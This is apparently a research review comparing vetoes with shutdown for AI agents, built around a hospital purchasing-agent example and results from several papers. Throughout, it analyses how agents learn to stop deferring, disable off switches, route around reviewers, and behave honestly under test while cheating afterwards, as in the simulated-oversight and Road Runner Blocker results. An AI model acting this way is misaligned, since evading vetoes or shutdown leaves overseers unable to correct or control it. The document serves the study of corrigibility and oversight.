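A veto, unlike shutdown, lets the agent use the correction on its next order. Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent gets the same bulk offer on syringes every week, and the syringes either suit the hospital or don't. If the manager cancels the first order, the agent can buy from the usual supplier from then on, which is worth 3 a week. If she switches the agent off instead, the lesson is lost unless somebody passes it on to its successor.

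An agent with only an off switch also sees one-sided evidence. If it is still running, the manager has never pressed the switch, so its record contains only approvals. An agent under a standing veto also sees refusals, and can learn from them which orders the manager dislikes.

### How learning removes the reason to ask

In the one-round game, the agent was 80% sure that the syringes suited the hospital, and it did best to ask as long as the manager's error rate, *e*, was below one third. That limit falls quickly as the agent becomes more confident. A good order is still worth 10 and a bad one −20:

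| Agent's confidence that the order is good | Value of placing it without asking | Value of asking | Error rate below which asking is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |

Asking becomes less useful because it can prevent less harm. At 99% confidence, a perfect manager saves the agent only 0.2 per order on average, while a wrongful cancellation still makes it lose 10.

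The agent can stop deferring after a single approval. Suppose the manager is wrong one time in ten and her mistakes are independent of each other. One approval raises the odds that the syringes are suitable from 4 to 1 to 36 to 1, or 97%. The next week, placing the order without asking is worth 9.2 and asking is worth 8.7, so the agent stops asking. If it did ask and she refused, the refusal would cancel out her earlier approval and return the agent to 80% confidence, where it would still rather place the order than drop it. Since neither answer would change what the agent prefers to do, having to follow her answer can only make it worse off. One approval is enough for any error rate between zero and one third.

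A cancellation lowers the agent's confidence to 31%. That is too low for it to place the order without asking, but proposing the order again is still worth 1.4. After a second cancellation, its confidence is below 5% and proposing is worth less than doing nothing, so it stops proposing. A single approval, by contrast, is enough for the agent to stop asking permission.

These numbers exaggerate the speed. A manager who misread the contract in the first week will probably misread it again, so her second answer is weaker evidence than her first. Her approval of syringes is also poor evidence about infusion pumps. An agent that keeps encountering unfamiliar orders still has a reason to ask her about them, but it stops asking about familiar ones. The danger then is that a familiar order has changed, for example because the syringe supplier has switched to a different needle without telling anyone.

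#### From a benefit to a loss

While the agent is 80% sure, the veto of a manager who is wrong one time in ten raises the expected value of each order by 2.8. Once the agent is 99% sure, her veto lowers it by 0.8. If the agent has to give up 2 to disable the standing veto, it makes up that loss within three orders.

Learning gives the agent more reason to resist a cancel button but less reason to resist an off switch. Suppose the agent's later work is worth 50, and the manager shuts it down over any order she thinks is bad. The agent then loses 10.2 by submitting an order at 80% confidence but only 6.2 at 99%, because it proposes fewer bad orders, so she shuts it down less often. It still loses nearly eight times as much under the off switch as under the cancel button.

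### Obedience falls as the robot learns

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied this decline over many rounds. In each round, a human orders a robot to take some action, and the robot then chooses whether to obey or do something else. The order works like a veto in which the human also picks what the robot should do instead. Both want the same outcome, but only the human knows what she values, and she sometimes orders an action that isn't the best one for her.

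*Obedience* is the probability that the robot follows the human's order. The *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward it gets, on average, compared with following every order. If the human always gives the best order, the best robot always obeys. If she sometimes errs, the best robot earns more than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying. As the robot learns what she values, its obedience approaches the share of her orders that are best, so if she gives the best order 90% of the time, its obedience approaches 90%.

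By then the human's orders no longer restrain the robot, because it follows only those that match what it would have done anyway. In simulations with ten possible actions, obedience fell until the robot obeyed only when the human ordered the best action. When the human made more mistakes, the robot had more to gain from disobeying in the long run, but it took longer to learn what she wanted because her orders were weaker evidence.

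All this assumes that the robot has the right model of the human. Milli and colleagues also tested robots whose models had too few or too many features, meaning properties of an action that might matter to her, such as its price. A robot whose model lacked features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

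One of the paper's small examples shows the problem with missing features. Suppose the purchasing agent compares three suppliers on only price and delivery, and they score 1, 0 and −1 on both. No weighting of price and delivery makes the middle supplier the best choice. If the manager orders from it because its boxes fit the ward's shelves, the agent can only treat her order as a mistake, however often she repeats it.

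Milli and colleagues suggest two safeguards. One is for the robot to estimate the human's preferences by maximum likelihood, picking the preferences that make her orders most probable and ignoring its own prior beliefs. With a suitable limit on how strong those preferences can be, this robot follows her first order whenever any preferences in its model would make that order best. It is at least as obedient to the first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of her preferences. It also behaves the same if it misjudges how error-prone she is, unlike the theoretically best robot.

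The other safeguard is a trial period. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model could explain each one individually. If the model often can't, the robot treats it as incomplete and keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without a trial period when features were missing from its model, and just as well when none were missing.

### When the agent has the wrong goal

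*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is an advantage or a flaw that such agents treat human intervention as evidence, and cites Milli and colleagues for the more favourable view. Carey (2017) takes the critical view in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In the CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) framework, an agent learns a human's goal by interacting with her.

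In Carey's example, an agent can take a safe action, which is always worth 1, or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 if the human has one kind of preferences and −50 if she has the other, and the two kinds are equally likely. One agent in ten has a sign error that makes it value the risky action at 54 when the true value is −50. Since 2 and 54 are both more than 1, this agent takes the risky action whatever she orders. In 5% of cases, the agent has the error and the risky action is worth −50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human does badly on average whatever strategy she uses.

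Learning doesn't fix the faulty agent. It can correctly infer the human's preferences from her orders and still mistake a bad action for a good one, or the reverse.

The faulty agent first ignores ordinary orders, before the example includes any way to shut it down. When Carey adds a shutdown instruction, the agent ignores that too. If the designers hard-code the agent to obey shutdown, the human can order the safe action and shut down any agent that disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. A hard-coded veto that imposed the safe action would be worth 1, because the faulty agent would do something useful instead of nothing. But if the faulty agent can find a route that avoids the point where the human can stop it, it takes that route, and the expected value is negative again.

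Carey also doubts that a trial period would catch every fault. An agent might confuse two actions, for example by recording both "order a box" and "order a carton" as "order syringes". It would predict the manager's choices perfectly throughout the trial and then order cartons forever. If one of the confused actions were shutting down, the agent could ignore shutdown instructions permanently.

Carey's preferred remedy is a small, simple module that developers can verify separately and that overrides the agent even when the agent's beliefs or goals are wrong. This approach suits vetoes well. For example, a cancel button that blocks payment in the hospital's accounting system doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, though the agent may still have a reason to get around it.

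### Fully updated deference

Critics call a more general version of this worry *fully updated deference*. The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* uses an envelope to explain how an uncertain agent behaves. An AI's owner writes down its goal, seals it in an envelope and tells the AI to pursue whatever is inside. The AI guesses that the goal is to make paperclips. When the owner says this is wrong, the AI stops, because the owner knows what is in the envelope.

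The objection is that an AI in this position can study its owner's past behaviour, predict what the owner will object to and work out why, instead of just waiting for corrections. Once it has learned everything it can, another "no" gives it no new information. If all its evidence still favours making paperclips, it keeps making them. The purchasing agent that stopped asking after one approval is a small example.

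One reply is that an agent with correct beliefs should carry on, since it is then doing what its owner wants. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent of this kind that knows everything the human's decision depends on will still shut down whenever she asks, provided that it can control whether it shuts down and she never requests an unnecessary shutdown. Together these requirements are demanding, and an agent that met them would hardly need the request. The last one fails if the human even occasionally requests a shutdown by mistake.

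Another reply is that an agent may never finish learning, because what people want changes. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that a ward replaces its pumps and the syringes no longer fit. However many times the manager has approved the order, the agent can't be more than 95% sure the following week that it is still right. By the table above, asking is still the agent's best option as long as the manager is wrong less than 9.5% of the time.

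Neither reply helps if the agent's model rules out the truth, as in Carey's example. Such an agent can become very confident of something false and stop deferring when it most needs correction. Uncertainty about goals is therefore a reasonable safeguard in an agent that models people well, but it protects poorly against mistakes in the agent's design.

#### Learning from somebody else

As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned, the agent might bypass the manager and learn from another source. Suppose a nurse can tell the purchasing agent whether the syringes suit, and is wrong only 2% of the time, compared with 10% for the manager. If the agent is 80% sure beforehand that they suit and follows the nurse's advice, each order is worth about 7.8, or about 7.0 if the manager can also cancel it. The manager's answer never gives the agent a reason to change its mind, because the nurse's answer always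 outweighs it. If the agent gave up 2 to disable the manager's veto, it would again recover the loss in three orders.

An agent that is still unsure of its goal has more reason to disable an off switch early than to disable a veto early. If the nurse has a standing veto, the agent can consult her first and disable the veto later, if at all. Waiting is riskier with an off switch, because the agent can learn only while it is running.

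### A multi-step game in which "no" is permanent

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes rewarding deference directly, which avoids the decline. (*Corrigible* means willing to accept correction and shutdown.) In each round the agent can propose an action and wait for an answer, act without approval, or switch itself off. It gets +1 for waiting and −1 for either alternative. Other rewards, with progressively smaller weights, are for keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task, in that order.

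If the gaps between the weights are large enough, the best policy in a single round is always to wait for the human's answer. This holds whatever each side knows and however often the human makes mistakes, because the agent gets the reward for waiting whether she says yes or no. Its reason to wait therefore doesn't shrink as it learns. The one-round proof doesn't require shutdown to be permanent, so it applies equally to a veto.

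In the multi-round setting of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a "no" from the human turns the agent off permanently. The 2026 workshop version specifies that the rest of the world carries on while the agent stays off. The human therefore cannot refuse one action and let the agent continue. Several of the paper's results depend on this shutdown rule.

The paper first proves that no agent maximising a single ordinary reward can meet all the usual conditions for corrigibility in every environment of a certain kind. Part of the proof is the familiar point that an agent avoids a permanent off state worth 0 if it expects any positive reward from carrying on. If "off" lasted only one round, the agent would keep its later rewards, so this part of the proof would apply only to the reward lost in that round. The rest of the proof concerns agents that tamper with their own rewards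 or cause a catastrophe because doing so increases their reward. Those incentives don't involve the off switch, so they remain in an agent that faces only vetoes.

Another theorem limits the probability that an imperfectly trained agent will ever act without approval, lie or do something irreversible. Its proof changes one decision at a time and assumes the worst possible effect on every later round. The reward for waiting has to outweigh that effect, and giving this reward more weight is enough only if the discount factor is below 0.5. For more patient agents, the paper suggests capping rewards instead. Agents with a discount factor below 0.5 have little reason to disable a standing veto anyway.

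The theorem wouldn't need this restriction if a "no" cancelled one action and left later rounds unchanged, because there would be no later effect to outweigh. The bound also weakens quickly over time. With a discount factor of 0.4, ten rounds multiply the effect of any training error by more than 6,000.

The difficulty with patient agents comes from their incentives as well as from the proof. Suppose the agent earns the reward for waiting only while it is on. By waiting instead of acting without approval, it gains 2 in the current round. If the human then says no and shuts it down, it loses 1 in every later round. Counting only this reward, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 does better to act without approval when the chance of a "no" is above about 2%. At a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is 22%. Under a veto, the agent would keep earning the reward after each refusal, so it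 would always wait.

The paper also relies on permanent shutdown to guarantee that the human benefits, because it measures the benefit against switching the agent off at the start and leaving it off. As printed, the guarantee has little practical use because it requires the worst safe round to be worth as much as the best possible one, and even then it holds only if training produces no errors.

### Deferring by choice in the Oversight Game

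In *The Oversight Game*, a trained system with fixed behaviour proposes an action in each round. A second policy, which can learn, chooses whether to *play* (carry out the proposal) or *ask*. At the same time, the human chooses whether to *trust* the system or *oversee* it. She can replace the action or shut the system down only if the policy chooses *ask* and she chooses *oversee*. Otherwise, the system carries out its proposal.

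The main theorem concerns an agent that stops asking in one particular state, for example whenever it is about to order gloves. If this makes the agent better off, it can't make the human worse off. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- Each player's value is the sum of a shared part and a private part, and players can't affect their own private part.
- The human's private part doesn't fall when the agent asks less often. The paper calls this the *ask-burden* assumption, and it excludes a human who benefits privately from being asked.

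When the agent stops asking, the private part of its payoff stays the same, because only the human's behaviour can change that part. Any gain to the agent must therefore come from the shared part, so the human gets it too. By the ask-burden assumption, the private part of her own payoff does not fall.

Under these conditions, the decline in asking that Milli and colleagues found would not harm the human. But the conditions come close to assuming that the agent already agrees with her about when to ask. The paper calculates what happens if each player also has a small private reward. With private rewards of up to 0.01 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent could benefit from not asking while the human lost up to 4. That is nearly as much as the purchasing agent lost to the whole standing veto when the manager cancelled one action in ten.

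#### Results from a gridworld and from language models

The first test used a 10-by-12 grid. The system had learned an efficient path to a goal before the experimenters put lava across it in three places. The human could recognise lava but didn't know the way, so when she intervened, the system took a random safe step. The system and the human received the same penalties: 50 for entering lava, 0.1 for asking, 0.1 for overseeing and 0.05 for each step. During training, the rate of safety violations fell from about 15% to zero. The system asked and the human oversaw about half the time at first and about 28% of the time by the end, and they still reached the goal.

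The second test used 144 tasks in which an assistant with access to tools gets vague instructions. In one task, it has to give guests access to a smart lock without a confirmed guest list. Two language models, each with about 30 billion parameters, trained on 114 of the tasks, one as the agent and the other as the human. On the other 30 tasks, their average reward rose from about −20 to 8.4 over ten training runs. The agent asked in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones. The model in the human's role oversaw 99.8% of risky states and 2.7% of safe ones.

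The two models learned to reserve oversight for the risky moments. But real people might not coordinate as well with an agent. The agent also had an unusual reason to keep asking, since the system that proposed the actions never learned from the corrections. In the gridworld, it would propose the same step into the lava every time, so the agent always needed to ask there. If the system had learned to avoid the lava, the agent would soon have had nothing to ask about.

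The gridworld also left out most of what would make an agent resist, because its rewards were all penalties, with nothing for reaching the goal. If being off was worth 0, an agent trained this way would gain from shutdown, whereas an agent with a lot of valuable work still to do would have a reason to avoid it.

The most important limitation is that deference is always voluntary. The human can't stop an agent that chooses to play, a rule the paper adopts to isolate the reasons an agent might have to defer. An agent could therefore avoid both a veto and the penalty for asking by playing. This means the game can't show whether an agent would disable a cancel button that works without its cooperation.

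### When the human learns too

Tong keeps the rule that nobody can override an agent that doesn't ask, but gives the agent and the human private information and lets both learn over repeated rounds. In the warehouse example, the robot doesn't ask about the damaged shelf bracket because it expects the operator to approve the retrieval anyway. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30% and intervenes only above 34%.

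Over several rounds, her estimate can rise past 34% in two ways. She can watch the results of the robot's work. The less clearly those results distinguish a sound shelf from a damaged one, the longer this takes. Or the robot can ask even though she will approve this time. If it asks only when there is a hazard, she knows about the hazard from the next round on. Asking this way beats never asking if the robot thinks the chance that she minds stacks falling is at least 12% divided by the discount factor. That threshold is about 12% for a discount factor of 0.99 and 24% for 0.5.

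In the warehouse, the robot would gain nothing from sending the signal. With a damaged bracket, 90% of retrievals end in a fall or a dropped item, which never happens on a sound shelf. The other 10% look normal at first but are followed by some instability, which raises her estimate from 30% to 46%. One retrieval is therefore always enough to make her intervene next time, and sending the signal beforehand would only add the penalty of 100. The signal wouldn't prevent the first accident either, because Tong assumes here that the human considers a request only from the next round.

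In Tong's model, repetition gives the robot more reason to ask, because the operator learns that the robot has seen something she can't, and this makes her veto useful to both of them. Milli and colleagues found the reverse, since their robot learned what the human wanted and needed her less. Tong's robot learns what the operator values mainly from her interventions, and it learns nothing more about her preferences as long as she approves everything.

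In Tong's analysis, the robot proposes the same retrieval every round, even after the operator knows about the bracket. She stops it each time, incurring a penalty of 100. Shutting the robot down permanently would incur that penalty only once, and would be better here because the robot has nothing else to do. If it could learn from her refusal and fetch an item from another shelf, the veto would be the better choice.

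## Do agents trained under frequent overrides learn to avoid them?

An agent can learn to avoid vetoes without reasoning about them. Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever brought it high reward. If vetoes lower the purchasing agent's reward during training, anything it happens to do that leads to fewer vetoes can become a habit.

Vetoes give a learning algorithm far more examples than shutdowns do. If the agent trains on 10 million orders and the manager cancels one in ten, it goes through a million cancellations. A permanent shutdown happens at most once, and the agent can't learn from it afterward. Developers can imitate shutdown by ending an *episode* (one attempt at a task) early and then starting the next, which may give the algorithm thousands of imitation shutdowns to learn from. But an agent can easily finish training without experiencing anything like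 a permanent shutdown.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that it is usually the training process that adapts. Once developers freeze the policy, it generally won't change if its actions start to have different consequences. So if a manager starts vetoing a frozen agent's orders only after deployment, her vetoes can't train it to avoid her, whereas vetoes during training can shape its later behavior. A language model is a partial exception, because it can read about a veto and respond within the same task.

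### Interruptions that an agent learns to ignore

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so it earns nothing for that trip. This gives the robot more reason to stay indoors than its designers intended. Each stop counts as a veto rather than a shutdown because the robot soon goes back to work.

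An *interruption* in this framework has three parts: a rule for when to interrupt, a replacement policy (such as stepping back from a cliff), and a probability θ that pressing the button takes effect. The agent follows the replacement policy during the interruption, then returns to its own. An agent is *safely interruptible* if it still learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again, so that it neither avoids nor seeks interruptions.

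Whether an agent has this property can depend on one detail of how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After every action, both move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best action available next
- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the action that actually happens next

Suppose the purchasing agent starts each day by opening one of two pages. An order from the offers page is worth 10, but the manager cancels half of these orders, and a cancelled order is worth 0. An order from the catalogue page is worth 7, and nobody checks it. When the manager cancels an order, the training record shows that the agent placed no order, so its estimate for placing one stays at 10. Q-learning therefore gives opening the offers page a value of 10γ. Sarsa averages over completed and cancelled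 orders, which gives 5γ. Both methods give opening the catalogue page a value of 7γ, so the Q-learning agent keeps opening the offers page, while the Sarsa agent learns to avoid the manager by using the catalogue.

The rate of vetoes matters as well as their number, because the Sarsa agent switches to the catalogue only if she cancels more than 30% of orders on the offers page. Orseau and Armstrong also give a simple fix, Safe Sarsa, which computes the update target using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed.

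Their proof for Q-learning requires the button to fail sometimes. If the manager always cancelled orders from one supplier, the agent would never learn what those orders were worth. Under one schedule that satisfies the theorem, the chance of failure is 1 divided by the square root of the number of times the agent has visited its current state. One cancellation in ten fails after 100 visits, and one in a hundred after 10,000. A hospital could accept these failure rates for glove orders, but not for an emergency stop.

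The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. An agent can't leave a permanent off state, so the result covers vetoes and temporary stops but not final shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong give a similar proof for an idealised agent. They present it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down, but it also concerns an agent that people repeatedly interrupt and then release.

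### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalised this work. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the action that the policy selects is the one that happens. Their *modified-action* version adds a function

P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that action *a* happens in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. The function can represent a manager who cancels orders or a worn-out motor that no longer turns a robot's wheel. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who tests how the agent behaves somewhere else before letting it act.

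An agent can lose less reward to such modifications in two ways, and Langlois and Everitt define an incentive for each. An algorithm has an *adversarial state incentive* if it favours policies that steer towards states with less oversight, for instance by hiding or by disabling an off switch in advance. It has an *adversarial policy incentive* if it favours policies shaped so that the override doesn't trigger. A purchasing agent shows the state incentive if it moves its orders to a page that nobody checks, and the policy incentive if it keeps each order just below the size that the manager cancels.

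In an ordinary decision process, the usual objectives of reinforcement learning all lead to the same best policy. Langlois and Everitt proved that they come apart once something modifies the agent's actions:

| What the algorithm aims for | Example | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest total reward, ignoring how it comes about | Evolution strategies, which try out variants of a policy and keep the best | Yes | Yes |
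| Correct values if the best action always follows | Q-learning | No | No |
| Correct values if the agent's own choice follows | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Correct values if the executed action follows | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn the best policy for a world without overrides, even when trained with overrides. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one. Its objective can also have no solution, in which case the convergence proof doesn't apply.

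The drawback for the manager is that an agent that ignores vetoes goes on proposing the orders she cancels.

#### The simulated-oversight task

Langlois and Everitt tested the theory on a task in which a supervisor tries out the agent's policy in simulation. The agent first chooses between doing a job in simulation and doing it for real, and the environment carries out that choice 90% of the time. In either place, it can complete the job honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward:

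| | Complete | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Real | 2 | 3 |

When the agent reaches the real job, the supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the answer is "exploit", the supervisor forces the agent to abort, for a reward of −3. Four algorithms trained for 10 million steps each, in 100 separate runs, and each algorithm arrived at the same policy every time. The averages in the last column follow from the task's rules:

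| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In the real job | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that chose the real job and completed it honestly would average a reward of 1.8 if it also behaved honestly in simulation. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa do far worse because the supervisor catches them almost every time. Empirical Sarsa avoids the supervisor by staying in the simulation. The evolution strategy behaves well under test and cheats afterwards, though it needed vastly more training data to learn this. Langlois and Everitt consider the two algorithms with the lowest reward arguably preferable, because their constant failures make the flaw in the reward obvious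 to the supervisor.

#### The off switch and the whisky

The other two tasks come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small grid-based tests for safety problems. In the off-switch gridworld, an agent can walk straight to a goal past a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing it for the rest of the episode, or it can first make a detour to a button that disables the interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the gridworld with language-model agents, reports a score of 42 for the direct route in 8 steps, if the agent isn't frozen, and 38 for the detour in 12. A frozen agent never reaches the goal, so the direct route averages no more than 21, and an agent that maximises its average reward presses the button.

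In the whisky gridworld, a bottle stands on the agent's way to the goal. Drinking it brings a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid, in which 90% of moves after drinking were random and mostly led away from the goal. They report 15 runs of 100 million steps on both tasks, although an appendix gives 10 runs of 10 million.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
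|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The algorithms that left the off switch alone were also the ones that damaged themselves by taking a drink that scrambled their moves. An algorithm can't distinguish this scrambling from a supervisor's overrides, so it either allows for both or ignores both. Virtual Sarsa's result on the off switch is less certain than it appears in the table, because individual runs went back and forth between the two routes.

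Whether an algorithm learns to avoid overrides or ignores them depends on which action it assumes will come next. Leike and colleagues had suggested that it depends on whether the algorithm learns about the policy it is following or, like Q-learning, about another one. But Virtual Sarsa learns about the policy it is following and still ignores overrides.

A designer can sometimes get the right behaviour on both tasks by choosing what to record. If the training record shows the move the drunk agent chose, with the stumble as its consequence, a Q-learning agent learns to avoid the whisky. If the record shows the frozen agent's action as standing still, a Q-learning agent ignores the off switch. Similarly, if the purchasing agent's record had shown "ordered syringes, received nothing" after each cancellation, even a Q-learning agent would have moved to the catalogue page.

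An agent should plan for some interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that people stop every night at 2 a.m. for an hour. It shouldn't resist being stopped, but it should avoid leaving an order half placed at 1:59. An agent that acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it wouldn't take that precaution.

### A human who blocks moves in video games

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a human watch an agent learn three Atari games, slowed down so that the person could keep up. Whenever the agent was about to do something the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, the human vetoed that action and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. After about 4.5 hours, a neural network trained on the human's decisions, called the Blocker, took over.

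The agents learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well without a single catastrophe, while agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. A catastrophe in Pong was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was the agent shooting its own barriers. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the best Blocker cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

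An earlier Blocker for Road Runner failed. Agents in this game can discover that dying at the right moment lets them replay part of the first level, where they score more than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to catch it. That position looked unlike anything the Blocker had learned to stop, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

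This is the clearest case in these experiments of an agent learning to get around frequent vetoes. The agent tried moves partly at random, with no plan to defeat the Blocker, and the learning algorithm reinforced one that scored well and got through. The Blocker was an automatic imitation of the human, and its training data contained mistakes. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting the labels on 20,000 frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

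Frequent vetoes also taught the agents to attempt fewer catastrophes. Early in Pong, the agent attempted one about once every 166 observations. After 200,000 frames, it did so about once every 100,000. It still attempted one in about 1% of games, and stopped only when the researchers switched off further learning and made it always take its preferred action. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent kept partly forgetting how bad the penalty was, so the Blocker had to stay in place.

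Training a replacement for the human also takes longer as attempts become rare. The Pong Blocker needed 120 examples of attempted catastrophes, and the human took 0.8 seconds per observation. The agent made one attempt in 166 observations, so collecting the examples took about four hours. With an agent that already made only one attempt in 100,000 observations, it would have taken 110 days.

### Which kind of learner is a language model?

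The experiments so far all date from before 2025 and used small agents in grids and games. Developers mostly train current language models with *policy gradients*, which raise the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lower it for the rest. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one, REINFORCE, on a choice among options worth 1, 0 and −1, where the environment favoured whichever options the agent gave low probability. The evolution strategy learned to give the best option a low probability and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE averaged −0.54, slightly worse than Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt left explaining its behaviour to future work.

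Whether training treats a veto of a single action as part of the environment depends on what it does with the blocked step. Language model training usually gives credit or blame to whatever the model wrote. Suppose a model asks to order syringes and the surrounding software refuses. The model receives the refusal as more text, and the reward at the end changes the probability of the request along with everything else the model wrote in that attempt. Training therefore treats the veto as part of the environment, as if the model had ordered syringes and none had arrived.

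This puts language models among the algorithms that maximise total reward. If vetoes occur in training and lower the reward, a policy gradient favours requests that the reviewer will approve and routes that nobody reviews. The Road Runner agent, which was trained with a policy-gradient method, A3C, learned to use an unreviewed route. The simulated-oversight task is the one exception. A policy gradient measures the effect of what the agent proposed, but not of what it would have done in a separate test. The agent should therefore end up like Empirical Sarsa, hiding in the simulation, unless training also links the reward for the real job to behaviour in the test. These conclusions follow from the mathematics of the objective. An experiment on a large model could turn out differently, for example if the model never finds a way around the veto.

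The other option is to leave blocked steps out of the update. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* that policy-gradient methods typically do this when a supervisor replaces an action. The agent then gets no direct signal from the blocked proposal. But its earlier choices still get credit or blame for everything that followed, including the override, so it can learn to avoid situations where overrides happen. This again matches Empirical Sarsa.

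Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, trained simulated drones whose actions were sometimes overridden. Overridden steps didn't directly update the part of the network that chooses actions, but they did update the part that predicts future reward. The study found a problem unrelated to resistance. Overrides disturbed the drones' running memory of nearby traffic, so they were more likely to collide after getting control back. Drones that received a signal when their last action had been replaced did better, and the best design cut collisions after an override by 74%. So hiding overrides from an agent may make it less safe, but telling it about them gives it the information it would need to learn to avoid them.

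### Robots that learn from being stopped

Researchers who train real robots now often want them to avoid interventions. According to *SmoothRL* (2026), human intervention when a robot is about to fail has become a standard part of this training. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two methods that use these interventions. HIL-SERL stores the human's corrections as examples for the robot to learn from, and RLIF gives the robot a negative reward whenever a human steps in.

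Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show how the second method can go wrong. They simulated a lunar lander and a supervisor who pressed an emergency stop if it came down too fast near the ground. The lander trained with RLIF avoided the stop by staying away from the ground, and never landed. Many policies avoid interventions, but most of them fail at the task unless the supervisor intervenes on nearly every mistake. The paper's own method also penalises interventions, but keeps the agent close to an earlier policy that reflects some knowledge of the task. In a test with a stricter supervisor, landers trained this way succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 62% for RLIF.

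Their method also worked when the supervisor made mistakes, though wrongful stops lowered success more than missed ones. Landers still succeeded 95% of the time when the supervisor missed 99% of the moments that called for a stop, but success fell to 61% when 99% of otherwise good attempts ended in a wrongful stop. A wrongful stop ends the attempt, so the agent never sees what would have come next. When the supervisor consistently objected to some of an expert's normal manoeuvres, the landers found new ones, such as descending very slowly and circling back for a second try.

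One test by Pronovost and colleagues comes close to directly comparing a veto with a shutdown. A training algorithm can treat an emergency stop as *truncation*, where it estimates the reward that would have followed had the episode continued, or as *termination*, where it counts all later reward as zero. They removed the penalty for being stopped, which should have left the lander's policy unchanged. Under termination, the lander still learned to avoid the stop, and its success rate collapsed. In Langlois and Everitt's gridworld, by contrast, a Q-learning agent ignored an off switch that froze it for the rest of the episode, because the algorithm recorded the freeze as a series of steps in which the agent stood still. Whether an agent learns to avoid a stop can therefore depend on whether the training algorithm records the stop as the end of all future reward or as a series of blocked actions.

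## Which proposals for making agents accept shutdown also make them accept vetoes?

Developers can choose how training records a stop, but an agent that plans ahead may still work out that a stop would lower its reward. Some researchers have therefore looked for goals that give an agent no reason to resist. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea of a corrigible agent, which cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it even though rational agents have reasons to resist by default. Vetoes and shutdowns are both corrective interventions, but most proposals concern an off switch or a change of goal, and some stop working when the agent keeps its goal and continues operating after the intervention.

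### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The threat gives the AI a reason to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong's idea was to make the AI indifferent instead. In the version that *Human Control* analyses, an agent that receives a shutdown request also receives a compensating payment in its own utility:

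payment = value expected without a request − value expected with one

In the earlier syringe example, the bulk order is worth 10, the usual supplier's syringes 3 and the purchasing agent's later work 50, so the agent loses 60 from a shutdown and 7 from a veto. The payments must therefore be 60 for a shutdown and 7 for a veto, and the agent then ends up with 60 whatever the manager does.

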